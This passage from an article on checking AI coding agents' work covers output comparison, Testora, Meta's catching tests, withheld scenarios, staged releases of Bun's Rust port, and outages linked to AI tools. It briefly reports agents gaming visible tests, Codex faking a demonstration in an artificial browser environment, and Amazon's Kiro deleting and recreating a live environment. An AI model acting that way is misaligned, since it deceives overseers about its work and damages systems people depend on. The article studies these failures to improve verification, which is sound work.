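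When a change is supposed to alter the output, the team also has to decide which differences to ignore. The billing company could run the old and new exports on last month's invoices and get rows like these:

```
old: 1041,2026-03-02,Hill Ltd,100.00,20.00,120.00
new: 1041,2026-03-02,Hill Ltd,GBP,100.00,20.00,120.00
```

Every row differs, as expected, because the new file has an added currency column. Removing that column before comparing would make the rows match and hide the fault. It is better to require that the first six fields of each new row equal the old row. The agent's version fails this check, while a version with the currency last passes. A developer can write the check without knowing about the bookkeeper, as long as they treat existing column positions as something to preserve.

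### Asking whether a difference was intended

Writing a rule for every change takes time, so researchers have built tools that look for differences in behaviour and judge which ones are accidental. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) presents one called Testora. A language model reads a pull request and writes up to 40 short programs that use the changed code. Testora runs each program on the old and new versions and discards differences that disappear on a second run. A model then compares each remaining difference with the pull request's title, description and commit messages.

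One pull request to SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, was meant to let a function accept more kinds of arrays. Testora found that it also changed the function's result for the same 14 numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The pull request's description gave no reason for the result to change, so Testora flagged the difference, which the developers had missed when they merged the pull request.

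Across hundreds of pull requests to four Python projects, Testora found 19 regressions and 11 changes that had fixed a bug by accident. Pradel reported 13 of the regressions, and developers had confirmed 10 when the paper appeared. A check took about 12 minutes and cost $0.003 in model fees. The model that classifies the differences had 58% precision and 60% recall, so about four in ten of its warnings were false alarms, and it missed four in ten of the unintended differences it examined. Testora also misses any difference that its generated programs don't trigger, and the recall figure doesn't include these.

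Testora skips pull requests that change more than three main source files, which rules out anything like the Bun port. It also needs an accurate description of what people wanted. If the billing agent describes its own change as "adds a currency column after the customer name", the moved total looks intended. A team that uses such a tool to check agents' work should give it the original request instead of the agent's summary.

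Meta's catching tests pass on the old version of the code but fail on a proposed change. To write them, a model infers what the change is meant to do and lists ways it could go wrong. The model adds each fault to the old version and writes a test that detects it. The system then runs the test on the proposed change. Becker and colleagues found that this method produced at least one failing test for 7.9% of changes, compared with 4.0% when the model treated the change itself as the fault.

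A test may fail only because the change was meant to alter the behaviour it checks, so rules and language models filter the results before engineers see them. This filtering cut human review by about 70%. Even so, engineers confirmed only eight of the 41 reports they received as bugs (19.5%). Testora's rate was higher, at 58%, but the two aren't directly comparable because Pradel counted any unintended difference, while Becker and colleagues counted only bugs that engineers confirmed.

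### Scenarios the agent cannot see

An agent can fit its code to any test it can read, as happened with the key-value store that kept only seeds. StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, reported in early 2026 that it hides some checks from its coding agents by storing them outside the codebase. These checks are scenarios that describe what a user does and wants. A language model judges whether the finished software would satisfy the user. StrongDM also built imitations of outside services such as Slack so that it could run many scenarios without using the real ones. The company's description of the method doesn't include a measurement of how many faults it catches.

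For the billing program, a scenario could be: "Export March, paste it into this workbook, and check that the total is 12,480.00." A script could paste the export and recalculate the formula. The agent's version would fail this check, even if nobody at the company knows which column the formula uses.

Somebody has to collect the workbook and keep it out of the agent's reach. Each time the company tells the agent that its work has failed a scenario, the agent also learns a little about the scenarios. The company should still report failures, since even a bare failure message helped agents finish their chains in BOBA-Bench, but it should replace some scenarios from time to time. Scenarios share the main weakness of tests, which is that somebody has to think of each one.

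### Using the product

Other faults become obvious as soon as someone uses the program. In *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, Orosz (March 2026) described a bug on the front page of Claude.ai. The page showed its text box before the user's subscription details had loaded. When they loaded about a second later, the page reset the box and erased whatever the user had typed. According to Orosz, the bug affected every paying customer on every visit, and Anthropic fixed it three days after a complaint about it spread online.

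A person who started typing straight away would have found the bug in the text box, but a script that waited for the page to finish loading would not. Orosz assumes that an agent wrote much of the site, because Claude Code produces about 80% of Anthropic's code. Nobody has confirmed that an agent wrote the text box, so the case is better evidence about the missing manual check than about agents.

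Agents can do some of this work. Willison has them send requests to a running server, or control a real browser and look at screenshots, and then he turns each fault they find into a permanent test. Telling an agent to "explore" a new feature often leads it to try many parts of it. Willison also built Showboat, a tool that runs the agent's commands and saves the actual output in a document, which makes it harder for the agent to report results the commands didn't produce. Even with Showboat, somebody would have had to read the commands to discover the artificial browser environment in which Codex faked its demonstration for Luu.

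Testing the product by hand is slow, and people do it with a small amount of tidy data. The most useful testers know what customers do next. At the billing company, these may be the support staff, who have seen customers' workbooks.

### Reviewing behaviour as well as code

No one can read a change of a million lines carefully. Sumner reviewed the Bun port by checking that the reviewing agents were catching real differences between the Zig and Rust code, and by reading many of the files side by side. This was possible because the port followed the old code closely. A new feature has no old file to read alongside it, but a reviewer can still compare the program's behaviour before and after the change.

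For the export, the company could show the reviewer two spreadsheets with the changed cells highlighted, and ask whether the net amount, tax and total should each have moved one column to the right. Someone reading the code would see a single new item in a list of columns, which looks harmless.

Teams have to choose which changes need this attention. *Agentic Code Quality* (2026) recommends deciding by risk, the evidence that a change works, and the agent's record on similar work. It would bring people in only when automated checks break down, and leave them to decide questions of taste, intent and architecture. This is sensible for a prototype, but no automated check will catch the moved column unless the company has already built one for the export. For files and data that leave the company, it is safer to have a person review every change in behaviour.

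*Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) suggests looking more closely at a changed file when many other parts of the program, such as ten or more, call it. This is an easy way to find code whose failure would spread, but it counts only callers inside the codebase. The export function may have just one such caller, the button that customers press, and the count would not include the bookkeeper's workbook.

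### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, a few users get the new version while the company watches for problems and keeps the old version ready. Bun offers trial versions, called canary builds, which anyone can install with one command. Its Rust version was available as a canary build for much of the 14 weeks between the merge and the stable release of version 1.4.0 on 20 August.

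Prisma, a company that makes database software, had been having problems with memory leaks and with database connections that never recovered after a paused server resumed. It ran the same script on the stable version and the canary. The stable version passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds, while the canary stayed at about 118 MiB through 4,096 rounds. Prisma then launched a hosting service on the canary. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed", apart from a faster start on Linux.

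Just before the stable release, Piirainen wrote in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the repeated delays were a bad sign. Bun had missed several announced dates and had more than 5,000 open pull requests. The delays frustrated users but also gave people more time to find faults in the trial version.

The trial did not find every regression. Bun's release notes for version 1.4.1 list 202 fixed issues and label at least 15 of them as regressions in 1.4.0. Requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early. On Macs, Bun couldn't find addresses that a company's private network supplied. A command for deleting folders stopped working, which affected packages including Prisma's own database client; the comparison Prisma had published covered memory and connections.

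The release notes don't attribute these regressions to the port, and some probably have other causes. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) lists much other work in the same release, including rewritten modules for web traffic and fixes for over 2,900 issues. The release also added 1,517 tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun aims to replace. At least 15 regressions reached the stable version despite the larger test suite and months of trial use.

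Users also have to adapt to deliberate changes. A Japanese developer's upgrade log, エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), describes four things that broke in two small projects. In one, reading from a paused stream now returned a single piece instead of everything waiting, so the program received only part of its data. The log refers readers to Bun's list of breaking changes, so Bun's developers presumably intended at least some of these changes. The projects had few tests, and the developer checked the upgrade mostly by starting the programs and sending them requests.

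A trial reveals a fault only if affected users take part and use the feature while the trial is running. Suppose the billing company has 300 customers and gives the new export to 10 of them at random. If 40 customers have workbooks like the bookkeeper's, the trial group has about a 77% chance of including at least one of them. If the bookkeeper is the only one, the chance is about 3%. A trial in the middle of the month may miss the fault even if the bookkeeper takes part, because most customers export their invoices early the next month. The company should instead invite customers who use the export, and continue the trial until they have closed their books for the month.

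Monitoring can also miss broken behaviour. It easily detects a rise in crashes or failed requests, which would reveal a new version that cannot open old invoices. But it would miss a wrong sum in a customer's workbook, because the error leaves no trace on the company's servers. To find it, the company would have to ask the trial customers whether their totals still match those given by last month's method.

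Rolling back to the old version fixes later exports but does not correct accounts that customers have already submitted. The old version may also be unable to read data that the new one saved in a new format, so the team should test the rollback before release. For the export, the simplest safeguard is a setting that adds the currency column only for customers who ask for it.

### Outages linked to AI tools

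Few companies publicly link a failure to an agent's work. Orosz quotes a *Financial Times* report about Amazon, whose online shop had suffered a series of outages by March 2026. An internal briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors. It also said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve such changes. The quoted passages don't say which behaviour broke or whether tests covered it.

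The same newspaper reported that in December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let its agent Kiro change a tool that customers use to calculate costs. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the tool was unavailable for 13 hours. Orosz considers the engineers responsible, since they apparently gave the agent too much access. Comparing outputs or reviewing the finished code would not have prevented this, because the agent did the damage while working. An agent doesn't need permission to delete a live system in order to write code, so a company can withhold that permission.

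### Choosing the checks

Running every check on every change would cost more than most faults do. The table lists suggested minimum checks for common kinds of change, in addition to the full test suite. No study has tested this allocation, which is a judgement based on what each check can detect.

| Kind of change | Least set of further checks |
|---|---|
| Colour or layout of a screen | Someone looks at the screen |
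| New feature that leaves existing output alone | Examples from a person who knows the right results, a withheld scenario, and someone trying it out |
| Reorganised or translated code | Identical output from old and new versions on real inputs, then a staged release |
| Faster or cheaper code | Identical output on varied, realistic data, a speed test, and a review of how the code saves work |
| Files or responses that customers' own tools read | A comparison that preserves existing positions and names, a scenario with a customer's file, a person's decision on each difference, and a staged release |
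| Payments or stored data | All the checks in the row above, a trial on a copy of the data, and a rehearsed way back |

The currency column belongs in the fifth row, because customers open the export in their own tools. The suite passes, but the comparison of the first six fields fails on every invoice. The reviewer sees that the amounts have moved and sends the change back with the message "Keep the existing columns where they are." The agent moves the currency to the end of each row. The comparison now passes, and the bookkeeper's workbook gives the right total.

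The company then offers the new export to a few customers through one month-end. One customer's program accepts only rows with exactly six fields, so it rejects the file. The company could not have discovered this from the comparison or the workbook. It turns the new column off for that customer, adds the customer's example to its tests, and makes the column optional for everyone else.
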